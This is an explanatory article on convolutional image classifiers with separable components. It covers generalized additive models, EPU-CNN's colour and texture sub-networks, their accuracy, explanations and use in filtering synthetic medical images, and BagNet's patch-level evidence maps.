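# Convolutional networks with separable components for interpretable image classification

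## What makes an image classifier separable

Convolutional networks with separable components are image classifiers whose computation divides into parts that a person can inspect one at a time. Some run a separate small network for each visual property, such as colour or texture. Others score each patch of the image separately, or keep their filters apart by channel or by class. These designs aim to be interpretable, so that a person can find out how the classifier reached its answer. Standard convolutional networks make this difficult because of the way they combine information.

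### From pixels to probabilities

To a computer, a colour image is three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides filters over these channels. Each filter, or kernel, is a small grid of learned weights, often 3×3 for each incoming channel. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. These sums form the filter's feature map. For example, a filter with positive weights in its left column and negative weights in its right column produces large positive sums wherever a bright area lies to the left of a dark one.

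A non-linear step follows, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative response with zero. The feature maps of one layer then serve as the channels of the next, so later filters can combine edges into textures and textures into shapes. Pooling layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 block. The receptive field, the region of the input image that can influence a given unit, grows with each layer. It measures 3×3 pixels after one layer of 3×3 filters and 5×5 after two, and in a deep network it often covers the whole image.

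Many CNNs end by averaging each feature map to a single number and computing a weighted sum of these numbers for each class. The softmax function turns these sums, called class scores or logits, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Training adjusts all the weights together until the network assigns a high probability to the correct classes of labelled images. This procedure doesn't require any single filter to represent something a person could name.

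Although the last step is a plain sum, its terms are not separate pieces of evidence, because each late filter draws on every channel of the layer before it and, through the large receptive field, on much of the image. ReLU ties the inputs together further, because a little more evidence changes nothing if a unit's other inputs have already pushed its sum far below zero. Hiding a bird's beak may therefore lower the score for its species sharply in one photograph and hardly at all in another. Such interactions, where the effect of one part of the input depends on another part, are useful because the same yellow patch may be a beak in one picture and a leaf in the next. But they also mean that the beak has no fixed contribution to the score.

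### Scores that add up

A class score is additively separable if it has the form

s(x) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

where x1 to xn are parts of the input, b is a constant, and each function f depends on its own part alone. The functions themselves may be as complicated as the designer likes. Each could be an entire CNN. Only the way of combining them has to be simple.

The form comes from statistics, where generalized additive models have been used for decades. Such a model sets g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn), where E[y] is the expected outcome for a given input and g is a "link function" that puts the outcome on a suitable scale. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the usual link is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), so a score s corresponds to p = 1/(1+e^−s). Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020),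 in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each feature its own neural network and trained all the networks jointly. Because each network has a single input, one can plot its output as a curve. These curves and the constant b make up the complete model.

For example, suppose a classifier predicts from a photograph whether a banana is ripe, with b = −1.0. Colour contributes +2.0, texture −0.5 and lightness +0.7, so the score is 1.2 and the probability about 0.77. Setting the colour term to zero lowers the score to −0.8, a drop of 2.0. A second photograph has the same colour and lightness but a texture term of −3.5. Its score is −1.8, and setting the colour term to zero lowers it to −3.8. The drop is again 2.0 because the colour term does not depend on the rest of the picture.

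Contributions are exact for scores, but not for the probabilities computed from them. Colour raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.77 in the first photograph but only from 0.02 to 0.14 in the second. With many classes and a softmax, the difference between two class scores is still a sum of separate terms, so one can see exactly why one class scored higher than another.

A unit inside a standard CNN would pass the same sums through a ReLU. Removing colour would then lower the output from 1.2 to 0 for the first photograph but leave it at 0 for the second. A deep CNN applies ReLU at nearly every position of every feature map.

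Even an exact contribution needs a reference point. Adding 5 to the colour term and subtracting 5 from the texture term in every image would not change any prediction. Agarwal and colleagues remove this freedom by subtracting each function's average over the training data and adding it to the constant. A contribution of +2.0 then means two points more than that feature's average contribution. Correlated features cause a harder version of the problem, which centring does not solve.

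An additive model cannot represent interactions between features. How much accuracy it loses as a result depends on the data. When Agarwal and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, their additive model scored 0.830 on a measure where 1 is perfect, against 0.832 for an unrestricted neural network. On Californian house prices, its error was about 14% larger than the unrestricted network's. A compromise is to add terms for pairs of features, such as f12(x1, x2), as Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan did in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022). Each pair's term has to be plotted as a heatmap instead of a curve, and the number of pairs grows quickly, with 278 features making 38,503 pairs.

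Those examples use tables, whose columns already have names such as age or income, but images have no such columns. A model with a separate function for each pixel would be additive but useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Radenovic and colleagues instead passed bird photographs through ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, and trained simple classifiers on its output to score 278 attributes, such as orange legs or a needle-shaped beak. Their additive model then took these scores as input. The sum over attributes is exact, but it does not explain why a photograph received a high score for orange legs, because every attribute score may depend on interactions across the image. The model is additive in attributes and not in pixels, so a description of any classifier as "separable" needs to specify what it separates.

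### Four things that designers separate

One option is to separate visual properties. EPU-CNN, for instance, derives several versions of the image, each isolating a property such as lightness or the green-red balance, and gives each version its own network. The networks' outputs add up to the class score. A person can see how much each property contributed, although everything within each network still interacts.

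BagNet instead divides the image by location. It scores each small patch without regard to its surroundings and averages the scores, so a person can see where the evidence lies. In both designs the decision is a sum of parts computed independently, so the formula above applies. The features these parts measure can still vary together, as a banana's colour and texture do when it ripens.

Depthwise separable convolution works inside the layers. A standard filter does two jobs at once, since it responds to a spatial pattern and mixes the incoming channels. The depthwise version first applies one spatial filter to each channel and then mixes the channels in a pointwise convolution, a 1×1 step that ignores neighbouring positions. A standard layer with 64 channels in and 64 out contains 4,096 small spatial grids, while its depthwise counterpart contains 64, few enough for a person to look through.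 The mixing and the non-linear steps remain, however, so the class score is no more a sum of independent parts than in an ordinary CNN. (In an older sense of the word, a filter is separable if its grid is the product of one column and one row of numbers.)

Designers can also assign filters to classes. During training, gates switch off most filters for any given class, so each filter ends up being used for only one or a few classes. This makes it easier to tell which filters matter for "cat", but their responses still depend on all the layers below them. As with depthwise filters, the components become easier to inspect, but the decision does not become additive.

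### Building interpretability in, or explaining afterwards

All this effort would be unnecessary if one could train a standard CNN and explain it later. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. A gradient heatmap, or saliency map, marks the pixels where a small change would most alter the class score. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single input. The main attraction, as Lipton (2016) noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is that the network stays as it is, so explaining it does not reduce its accuracy.

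*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model computes them. A model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record may agree closely with an "explanation" based on race, because the three are correlated, even though the model does not use race. For images, a heatmap shows a location but not what the network did with the information there. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

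Experiments on heatmaps support part of this. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, review work in which many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. Such maps cannot describe what the network learned. This finding concerns particular methods, though. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that post-hoc methods can succeed, but standard training doesn't guarantee that they will.

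Rudin proposes instead to constrain the model from the start, for example by making it additive, so that the model is its own explanation. Many developers expect this to reduce accuracy, and *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) finds that this assumption still drives a general preference for post-hoc methods. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. The evidence for this view is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. For images, the claim is only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

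However, a model with a simple structure can still be hard to understand. Two years before Rudin, Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, since a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) requires an explanation of both what each part of a model does and how the parts combine. A doctor who knows the effect of age and the effect of blood pressure still needs to know whether to add or multiply them. By this standard, an additive score explains how the parts combine, because it is their sum, but it does not explain what each part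 does, and in an image classifier each part may be a whole CNN.

### Three questions to ask of each design

Here, "interpretable" can mean that the explanation is faithful, that each part means something to a person, or that the explanation helps someone do a task. It is useful to test these claims separately.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" must be verified like any other. Researchers once made this claim about attention weights, which some language models use to weight the words of a text, but later work cast doubt on it. With an additive score, which is a sum of terms, one can easily check each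 term's contribution by removing it and recalculating the score. This check does not verify a designer's further claim that a high patch score means "the network has recognised an ear". Jacovi and Goldberg also think most methods cannot be perfectly faithful and ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, which somewhat weakens Rudin's argument that an imperfect explanation cannot earn trust.

Separable components are not necessarily meaningful. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as decomposable if a person can analyse its components independently, and additive models qualify. Lipton also requires the inputs to make sense, which excludes anonymous or heavily processed features. Whether inputs make sense to a given audience is partly an empirical question. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) provides a questionnaire measuring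 how well a group feels it understands each input of a model. It covers tabular data, and people can feel they understand an input without actually understanding it.

Usefulness is distinct from both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, even though the highlights would not reflect how it computed the answer. An accurate explanation can also fail to improve people's decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, one of the simplest additive models. Some participants saw its coefficients and others only its predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of a model with just two features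 could best predict its output, but they did not follow its good advice more closely than the others. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients were also less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In a later experiment, this difference nearly disappeared when the experimenters pointed out what was unusual, so the cause was probably too much information.

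Results for images are no more encouraging. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which people guessed ages from photographs with a model's help. The model's predictions improved their guesses, but adding heatmaps, whether genuine or random, made no significant difference to accuracy or trust. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM, a post-hoc heatmap method, with three built-in designs. Participants used only the explanations to pick the correct one of four predictions for a bird photograph. When the model was right, they succeeded 71% of the time with Grad-CAM and between 34% and 55% with the built-in designs. When the model was wrong, they succeeded 26% of the time with Grad-CAM, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The ranking is rough because Kim and colleagues had to simplify two of the built-in explanations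 so that participants could follow them, but it does not support the idea that built-in explanations are easier to use.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) sorts evaluations into three levels: real tasks with the intended users, simpler tasks with ordinary participants, and formal measures that involve no people. Most work uses only formal measures. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 128 papers, out of 18,254 on explainable AI, that had tested their explanations on people (0.7%). They examined only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned such tests, so the true share may well be higher, but even a tenfold undercount would put it at only 7%. Some researchers who ran no such test gave the reason that their method was explainable by design.

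## EPU-CNN: separate networks for brightness, texture and colour

EPU-CNN divides an image by visual property before any learning. Dimas, Cholopoulou and Iakovidis (2023), in *E pluribus unum interpretable convolutional neural networks*, took the name from the Latin for "out of many, one". A designer picks an ordinary CNN and makes one copy for each visual property. The result is a generalized additive model in which each function f is a whole CNN.

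Dimas and colleagues, at the University of Thessaly in Greece, had medical uses in mind. Doctors who examine the gut through an endoscope look for abnormal colour, while dermatologists judge moles by both colour and texture. A classifier that reported its evidence from colour and texture separately would be easier to check than one that only highlighted a region of the image.

### Four versions of one image

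The red, green and blue channels of an image are poorly suited to an additive model because they are strongly correlated, so a bright spot usually has high values in all three. The channels also do not match the way people describe colours. Dimas and colleagues therefore convert each image to CIE-Lab, a colour space in which equal numerical steps look roughly equal to people. The L channel holds lightness, the a channel runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the b channel runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

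These pairs come from the opponent-process theory of colour vision, which Hering proposed in the nineteenth century and Hurvich and Jameson developed in the 1950s. According to the theory, the visual system treats red and green as opposites, and blue and yellow too, which is why nobody sees a reddish green. The a and b channels become two of the model's four inputs, the green-red map and the blue-yellow map. Dimas and colleagues call such inputs perceptual feature maps.

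The lightness channel mixes broad areas of light and shade with fine detail, so EPU-CNN splits it again with a discrete wavelet transform. Each step of the transform applies a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes, and a high-pass filter, which keeps abrupt ones, then halves the resolution. The next step does the same to the low-pass output. After three steps, the low-pass output of a 128×128 image is a 16×16 grid, in which each number summarises a block about eight pixels wide. EPU-CNN enlarges this grid to the original size to make the light-dark map.

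The coarse-fine map is the highest-frequency band from the first step and contains little except sharp edges. It is called coarse-fine because fine textures have more edges in a given area than coarse ones do.

No sub-network receives the bands in between. Patterns of light and shade a few pixels wide can therefore influence the decision only if they also appear in the colour maps. This loss comes from the choice of maps, not from adding the scores. Designers may choose other bands or different maps, as long as people can make sense of each map and the maps carry complementary information ("orthogonal", in the paper's wording). The four maps are only approximately complementary, because an object's outline tends to appear in all of them, so shape information can reach even the colour sub-networks.

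### Adding four bounded scores

Each map goes to its own sub-network, and all the sub-networks share one architecture. Convolutional and fully connected layers reduce the map to a set of features. A final neuron combines these into a single number and applies tanh, an S-shaped function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. The sign of this number indicates which of two classes the map resembles, and its size indicates how strongly. The model adds the four numbers C1 to C4 to a learned constant β, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a probability:

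p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + C1 + C2 + C3 + C4))

In a model that tells apples (positive) from bananas (negative), with β = 0, one photograph might score 0.8 for light-dark, −0.3 for coarse-fine, 0.6 for blue-yellow and 0.9 for green-red. The scores sum to 2.0, so the probability of an apple is 0.88. The texture score (coarse-fine) favours a banana, but the other three outweigh it. Without the green-red score, the sum would be 1.1 and the probability 0.75; without the coarse-fine score, the sum would be 2.3 and the probability 0.91. These figures are exact because each sub-network's output depends only on its own map. With the official code, innoisys' *EPU-CNN*, a user can read all four scores after running the model once on an image, without a separate explanation method.

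Because tanh keeps each of the four scores between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −4 and 4, and with β = 0 the probability must lie between 0.018 and 0.982. Changing β moves both limits in the same direction, so β = 1 gives a range from 0.047 to 0.993. With only two maps and no constant, the model could never give either class a probability above 88%. These limits do not change how the model ranks images, but they matter to anyone who treats its probabilities as degrees of confidence.

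They may also affect the explanations. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for one image is −ln of the probability given to the correct class. At the upper limit of 0.982 this is still 0.018, so training keeps pushing every score towards 1 or −1. If most scores end up near these extremes, their sizes carry little information and the bars differ from image to image mainly in sign. There is some evidence of this in *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (2025). When Gatoula, Dimas and Iakovidis fed synthetic medical images to EPU-CNN models, the responses were generally large, and images with four weak responses were extremely rare.

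The sub-networks train together on a single loss, whereas the members of an ensemble usually train separately. For each training image, the error signal that reaches a sub-network is p − y, where y is 1 or 0 for the true class, multiplied by the slope of that sub-network's tanh. If three sub-networks already produce the right answer, p is close to y and the fourth learns almost nothing from the image. Training therefore does not make each sub-network as good a classifier as it could be by itself. It makes the total accurate. (Gatoula and colleagues also credit joint training with handling interactions between the properties, although the sum has no term for them.)

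For more than two classes, each sub-network produces one number per class and a softmax replaces the sigmoid.

### Accuracy against the undivided networks

To measure how much separation reduces performance, Dimas and colleagues built EPU-CNN versions of five networks and compared each with the original. Two were small CNNs of their own. Base I has seven convolutional layers in three blocks, and Base II adds a block that applies filters of several sizes in parallel. The other three were the widely used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169.

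The tests covered seven two-class tasks. The simplest, Banapple, uses photographs of bananas and apples that Dimas and colleagues collected from Flickr, with varied colours, backgrounds and arrangements. Three tasks separate normal from abnormal endoscopy images. KID has 2,352 images from swallowed capsule cameras, Kvasir has 4,000 images of the digestive tract, and Endovis has 800 images of the stomach. The other three tasks use skin photographs from the ISIC 2019 collection and compare carcinomas, melanomas and ordinary moles (nevi) in pairs, with 8,200 to 9,000 images per pair.

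Dimas and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the first figure is the AUC of the undivided network and the second is the AUC of its EPU-CNN version.

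| Base network | Banapple | KID | Endovis | Kvasir | Carcinoma / nevus | Carcinoma / melanoma | Melanoma / nevus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base I | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| Base II | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| VGG-16 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.89 |
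| ResNet-50 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.92 |

The separated version did better in 16 of the 35 comparisons, worse in 16 and equally well in 3. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between folds. Dimas and colleagues describe the results as better than or comparable to those of the undivided networks, which is fair for four of the five designs but not for ResNet-50. EPU-ResNet did worse on six of the seven tasks, by between 0.04 and 0.12, possibly because its four ResNet-50s are trained from random weights on a few thousand images. However, EPU-DenseNet also contains four very deep networks and lost little performance, so depth alone cannot explain the result.

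The largest gains all come from one task, carcinoma against nevus, where every design improved. On this task, the undivided ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 scored only 0.69 and 0.76, and their results varied widely from fold to fold. Both scored at least 0.90 on the other two skin tasks, so they probably failed to train properly on some folds. Excluding this task, the separated versions scored higher in 11 comparisons and lower in 16.

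Separation barely reduced the small networks' performance. The EPU-CNN version of Base II performed best overall among the separated models, with about 19 million weights, compared with 27 million for a single ResNet-50. Dimas and colleagues also tested another inherently interpretable design, which classifies images by how closely their parts resemble learned examples. Built on VGG-16, it scored below EPU-VGG on every task except Endovis.

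On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the EPU-CNN version of Base II classified 93.31% of the test images correctly. It reached 92.32% on photographs of healthy and diseased bean leaves, 93.20% on greyscale images of clothing and 99.44% on handwritten digits. For the greyscale sets it used only the light-dark and coarse-fine maps. These results show that the design works with more than two classes, but they do not show how much dividing the images into maps reduced accuracy, because the model was compared with other published CNNs and not with Base II on undivided images.

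### Reading the bars

For each image, EPU-CNN displays the four scores as a bar chart. Dimas and colleagues edited photographs to check whether the bars respond sensibly. They started with an apple that the model classified correctly and added a bite mark. The coarse-fine score still favoured apple, but less strongly. When they reshaped the apple to look like a banana, the coarse-fine score now strongly favoured banana, while the light-dark score changed in size but not in direction. Finally, they coloured most of the banana-shaped fruit yellow, leaving a reddish area. The blue-yellow score now favoured banana, while the green-red score still favoured apple.

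The colour change in that version also switched the light-dark score to banana, probably because yellow is lighter than red. The coarse-fine bar responded more to the object's outline than to the texture of its skin. The names on the bars describe the input each sub-network receives, not which pattern in that input it has learned to use.

The medical edits gave similar results. In an endoscopy image with a bleeding area, replacing the blood with normal tissue moved the green-red score from abnormal to normal. In a photograph of a melanoma, Dimas and colleagues removed a differently coloured part and made the outline more symmetrical, following a checklist that dermatologists use. All the scores then favoured a harmless mole. The published examples are only five edits to three photographs, so they show that the bars can change sensibly but not how often they do.

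The bars also help explain the model's errors. The model classified one photograph of an apple held in someone's hands as a banana. The green-red score strongly favoured apple, but the other three favoured banana, perhaps because of the shape and colour of the hands. For greenish bananas, the two colour scores disagreed, which is reasonable because both fruits can be green.

Averaging the scores over all images of a class gives a summary of the whole dataset. On Banapple, all four properties helped to separate the classes. On the endoscopy sets, only the two colour scores did. The light-dark and coarse-fine scores favoured the same class whether or not the tissue was normal. Such a score acts as part of the constant β and gives no information about the particular image, but it looks like evidence in that image's bar chart. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem in their additive models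 by subtracting each function's average, but EPU-CNN displays the raw scores. Dimas and colleagues considered only the two colour maps in their endoscopy examples.

They also trained models on every possible subset of the maps. On endoscopy images, the two colour maps alone reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for all four maps, so adding the texture maps made the model worse. On Banapple, all four maps together gave the highest AUC, 0.92, though blue-yellow and coarse-fine alone reached 0.91.

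For the skin images, the full model's green-red score was biased towards one class, either melanoma or carcinoma, in each of the three tasks. Dimas and colleagues concluded that green-red was not informative to the network for this task. But a model trained on the green-red map alone reached 0.87, slightly more than light-dark or blue-yellow alone. The map evidently contained useful information, but the full model did not need it because the other maps supplied enough. A property with a flat bar may therefore still be relevant to the diagnosis, even though this model makes little use of it.

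### A score for interpretability

Dimas and colleagues also tried to quantify interpretability. They reasoned that apples and bananas differ in all four properties, so ideally all four scores should be positive for an apple and negative for a banana. For each image, they compared the actual signs with this ideal using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If each item is a property paired with its sign, an image with three of four signs correct scores 3/5, or 0.6, and random signs would average about 0.37.

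The versions of Base I and Base II scored highest, with 72.4% and 72.6%. EPU-VGG reached 66.6%, EPU-DenseNet 64.6% and EPU-ResNet 62.9%.

The measure assumes that every property should favour the true class, which is false for many photographs. A green-red score that favours banana for a green apple may describe the apple's colour accurately, but the measure counts it as a mistake. A colour sub-network that recognised apples by their round outline would get a perfect result, even though its bar would mislead anyone who took it to be about colour.

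The measure mostly reflects how well each sub-network classifies by itself. It ranks the models in the same order as their AUC on Banapple, apart from a tie between VGG and DenseNet. It is a formal measure in the previous section's sense, meaning that it involves no people. Dimas and colleagues left studies with medical experts to future work.

### Relevance maps

Besides the bars, EPU-CNN produces a heatmap for each property, called a perceptual relevance map. It is meant to show which parts of the image led to the score. Unlike the bars, these maps are not exact, because of how EPU-CNN constructs them.

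The method calculates the Shannon entropy of each feature map from a middle layer of the sub-network. Entropy is zero when a map has the same value everywhere and high when it has many different values. The method averages the half of the maps with the highest entropy, removes low values using a threshold also based on entropy, and lays the result over the photograph. Dimas and colleagues compared three depths by eye and chose the fifth convolutional layer because it gave the cleanest pictures.

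This procedure never uses the weights that connect the middle layer to the score. Replacing all the later layers with random ones would therefore change the score but not the relevance map. A feature map that is zero except at one small lesion has low entropy, so the method may discard it even if it decided the outcome. A relevance map also has no sign, and its values do not add up to the score in the bar. With the misclassified apple, for instance, the blue-yellow map highlighted the apple while the blue-yellow score favoured banana. The map showed where the sub-network responded strongly, but not why that response counted against the apple.

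Dimas and colleagues tested the relevance maps with ROAD (Remove and Debias), a measure that replaces parts of an image with plausible filler and records how the model's confidence changes. If a map is accurate, replacing the regions it marks as important should lower the confidence, and replacing those it marks as unimportant should have little effect on it. The ROAD score is half the difference between the two changes. The maps scored between 0.06, on handwritten digits and clothing, and 0.16, on skin lesions. A score of 0.16 means that the two changes in confidence differed by 32 percentage points, so the maps carry information about the decision.

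The relevance maps also beat Grad-CAM, the post-hoc heatmap method, on all seven datasets, though only narrowly on Banapple (0.09 against 0.07). The comparison favoured them because Dimas and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the middle layer they had selected for their own method, rather than to the last convolutional layer, where it is usually applied.

*ArachNet* (Dimas, Kalozoumis and colleagues, 2024), a related network, does provide an exact breakdown by location. It adapts the design to outline the fluid-filled space around the spinal cord in MRI scans, with the aim of guiding small surgical robots. Each sub-network outputs a grid of numbers instead of a single one. The model adds the grids position by position and applies an activation function to obtain the outline. The grids therefore show exactly how much each property contributed at every point of the result, although each number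 still depends on a wider area of the input map.

### Judging synthetic medical images

Privacy rules and the cost of expert labelling make medical images scarce, so researchers train generators to produce synthetic ones, but not all of these are useful for training a classifier. A common measure of quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares a whole set of synthetic images with a set of real ones, using features from a network trained on everyday photographs. It cannot assess a single image or show what led to its score. Gatoula and colleagues used EPU-CNN to build an alternative called Interpretable Utility Similarity (IUS).

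Gatoula and colleagues train an EPU-CNN on real images, then average its four scores over unseen real images to get a baseline profile. In their examples, normal and abnormal tissue have separate baseline profiles. They run a synthetic image through the same model and calculate the cosine similarity between its four scores and the baseline. This measure ranges from −1 to 1 and depends on the direction of the two score vectors, not their magnitude. They call values of 0.8 or more "very high".

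Suppose the baseline is (0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9) and a synthetic image scores (0.7, 0.5, −0.6, 0.8). The similarity is 0.58, which counts as moderate. If the third score were 0.6 instead of −0.6, the similarity would be almost exactly 1. When all the scores are large, as they tend to be in EPU-CNN, a single wrong sign usually keeps an image out of the top category.

In the main experiments, Gatoula and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, another standard CNN, entirely on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. One training set contained only images with very high similarity, and the other was a random selection of the same size. The images came from two generators, a generative adversarial network and a variational autoencoder. (The AUCs below are percentages, so 50 corresponds to guessing.)

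Selection usually helped, but the gains varied widely. For capsule endoscopy images from the adversarial generator, it raised the AUC of ResNet-50 on the KID dataset from 83.9 to 90.6, but raised the AUC of InceptionV3 only from 90.4 to 91.0. The autoencoder's skin images were much poorer, and selecting among them raised the AUC of ResNet-50 from 61.9 to 85.0 for distinguishing carcinomas from moles. On APTOS, a set of retinal photographs, selection lowered the AUC of ResNet-50 from 93.6 to 90.5.

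The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 54.6%. That figure comes from InceptionV3 trained on a reduced set of KID images from the autoencoder, where the AUC rose from 59.5 to 92.0. In that run, the classifier trained on randomly selected images had barely learned anything, with an accuracy of 54%. With the full amount of data, the AUC for the same combination rose from 90.0 to 91.7, or about 2%.

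For greyscale images, Gatoula and colleagues replaced the two colour maps with two brightness bands, an idea from ArachNet. One band shows the darker half of the intensity range and the other the lighter half. With these bands, selection helped with breast ultrasound, raising the AUC of InceptionV3 from 82.0 to 89.5 with images from the autoencoder. It made little difference for most chest X-rays, but with X-rays from a diffusion model, a third type of generator, the AUC of InceptionV3 fell from 92.0 to 88.0.

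They also tested classifiers on real colonoscopy videos, counting a video as showing a polyp if at least five frames appeared to contain one. With the autoencoder's images, selection raised ResNet-50's AUC from 71.6 to 85.3. InceptionV3's AUC rose only from 78.2 to 80.3, with a standard deviation of about 17 points after selection.

It is not clear how much of the benefit comes from separating the visual properties. The four scores and the constant add up to the log-odds of the class, so the EPU-CNN usually classifies an image correctly and confidently when its profile matches the average for its class. Selecting such images removes those that do not look like their intended class, and an ordinary classifier trained on real images could do the same. Gatoula and colleagues compared their selection with random choice but not with that simpler filter.

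Unlike overall confidence, the separate scores indicate which property of a rejected image is unusual. In several blurred endoscopy images, for example, the coarse-fine score pointed the opposite way from the baseline. Other rejections are harder to interpret. For one synthetic retina, all four scores had the wrong sign. Gatoula and colleagues attribute this to missing blood vessels and flat texture, but the model would give the same result for a convincing picture of the opposite class.

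## BagNet: a class score added up from small image patches

BagNet scores each small image patch separately and averages the scores, rather than separating visual properties as EPU-CNN does. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced it in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* to make a network's decisions easier to trace. ImageNet, for years the main test of image classifiers, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from fish species to kitchen tools.

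BagNet builds on the "bag of words" model, which counts how often each word occurs in a document and ignores the order. Before CNNs, the best image classifiers did the same with "visual words", which are clusters of similar local features. If the classifier that receives the counts is linear, each occurrence of a visual word adds the same amount to the class score, whatever else is in the picture. On ImageNet, such models ranked the correct class in their top five for up to 75% of images. BagNet keeps the counting principle but takes its local features from a CNN.

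### A ResNet-50 confined to small patches

Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which add depth without enlarging the receptive field.

A 3×3 filter widens the receptive field by two steps of the grid it works on. At full resolution a step is one pixel, and each halving of the resolution doubles the step. BagNet-33 keeps only five layers of 3×3 filters, which widen the field from 1 pixel to 3, 5, 9, 17 and finally 33. Replacing the last of these layers as well gives BagNet-17, and replacing the last two gives BagNet-9. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a receptive field 483 pixels wide (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020, *PatchGuard*), more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel input.

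Brendel and Bethge explain on their code page, *bag of local features models*, that the whole image can be passed through the network because its small receptive fields have the same effect as splitting the image into patches. Neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart, so 24 patches of width 33 fit along each side of a 224-pixel image, or 576 in all. The network computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns these into a score for every class. The final score for each class is the average of its scores over all patches.

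### Why the evidence map is exact

ResNet-50 works in the opposite order, averaging the features over all positions before it classifies them. Let h1 to hN be the features at N positions, w the weights for one class and b a constant. The two orders are

s = w · (h1 + ... + hN)/N + b

s = [(w · h1 + b) + ... + (w · hN + b)]/N

and they always give the same number, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. Take two patches with features (3, 1) and (1, 3), weights (2, −1) and b = 0. The patch scores are 5 and −1, which average 2. Averaging the features first gives (2, 2), which also scores 2. A ReLU after the classifier would break the equality, since the patch scores would become 5 and 0 and average 2.5.

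Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, derives the same identity for ordinary classifiers that end in an average and a linear layer. A standard ResNet-50 therefore also has a grid of local scores that average to its class score, and class activation maps use this fact. But its local scores are not independent, because the receptive fields overlap so heavily that the score at the top left may reflect an object at the bottom right. BagNet-33's filters restrict each patch score to the pixels in its own 33×33 square, so the grid of patch scores is an exact evidence map. Brendel and Bethge suggest using such maps to test post-hoc heatmap methods, because the true contributions are known.

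However, BagNet's patches overlap, so the class score is not a sum over separate pieces of the image. Most pixels belong to 16 patches, and hiding one 33×33 square usually changes 64 patch scores. A deep network also still combines the pixels within each patch non-linearly. Brendel and Bethge define interpretability narrowly, as the way evidence from small patches adds up to a decision, and the map explains only that step.

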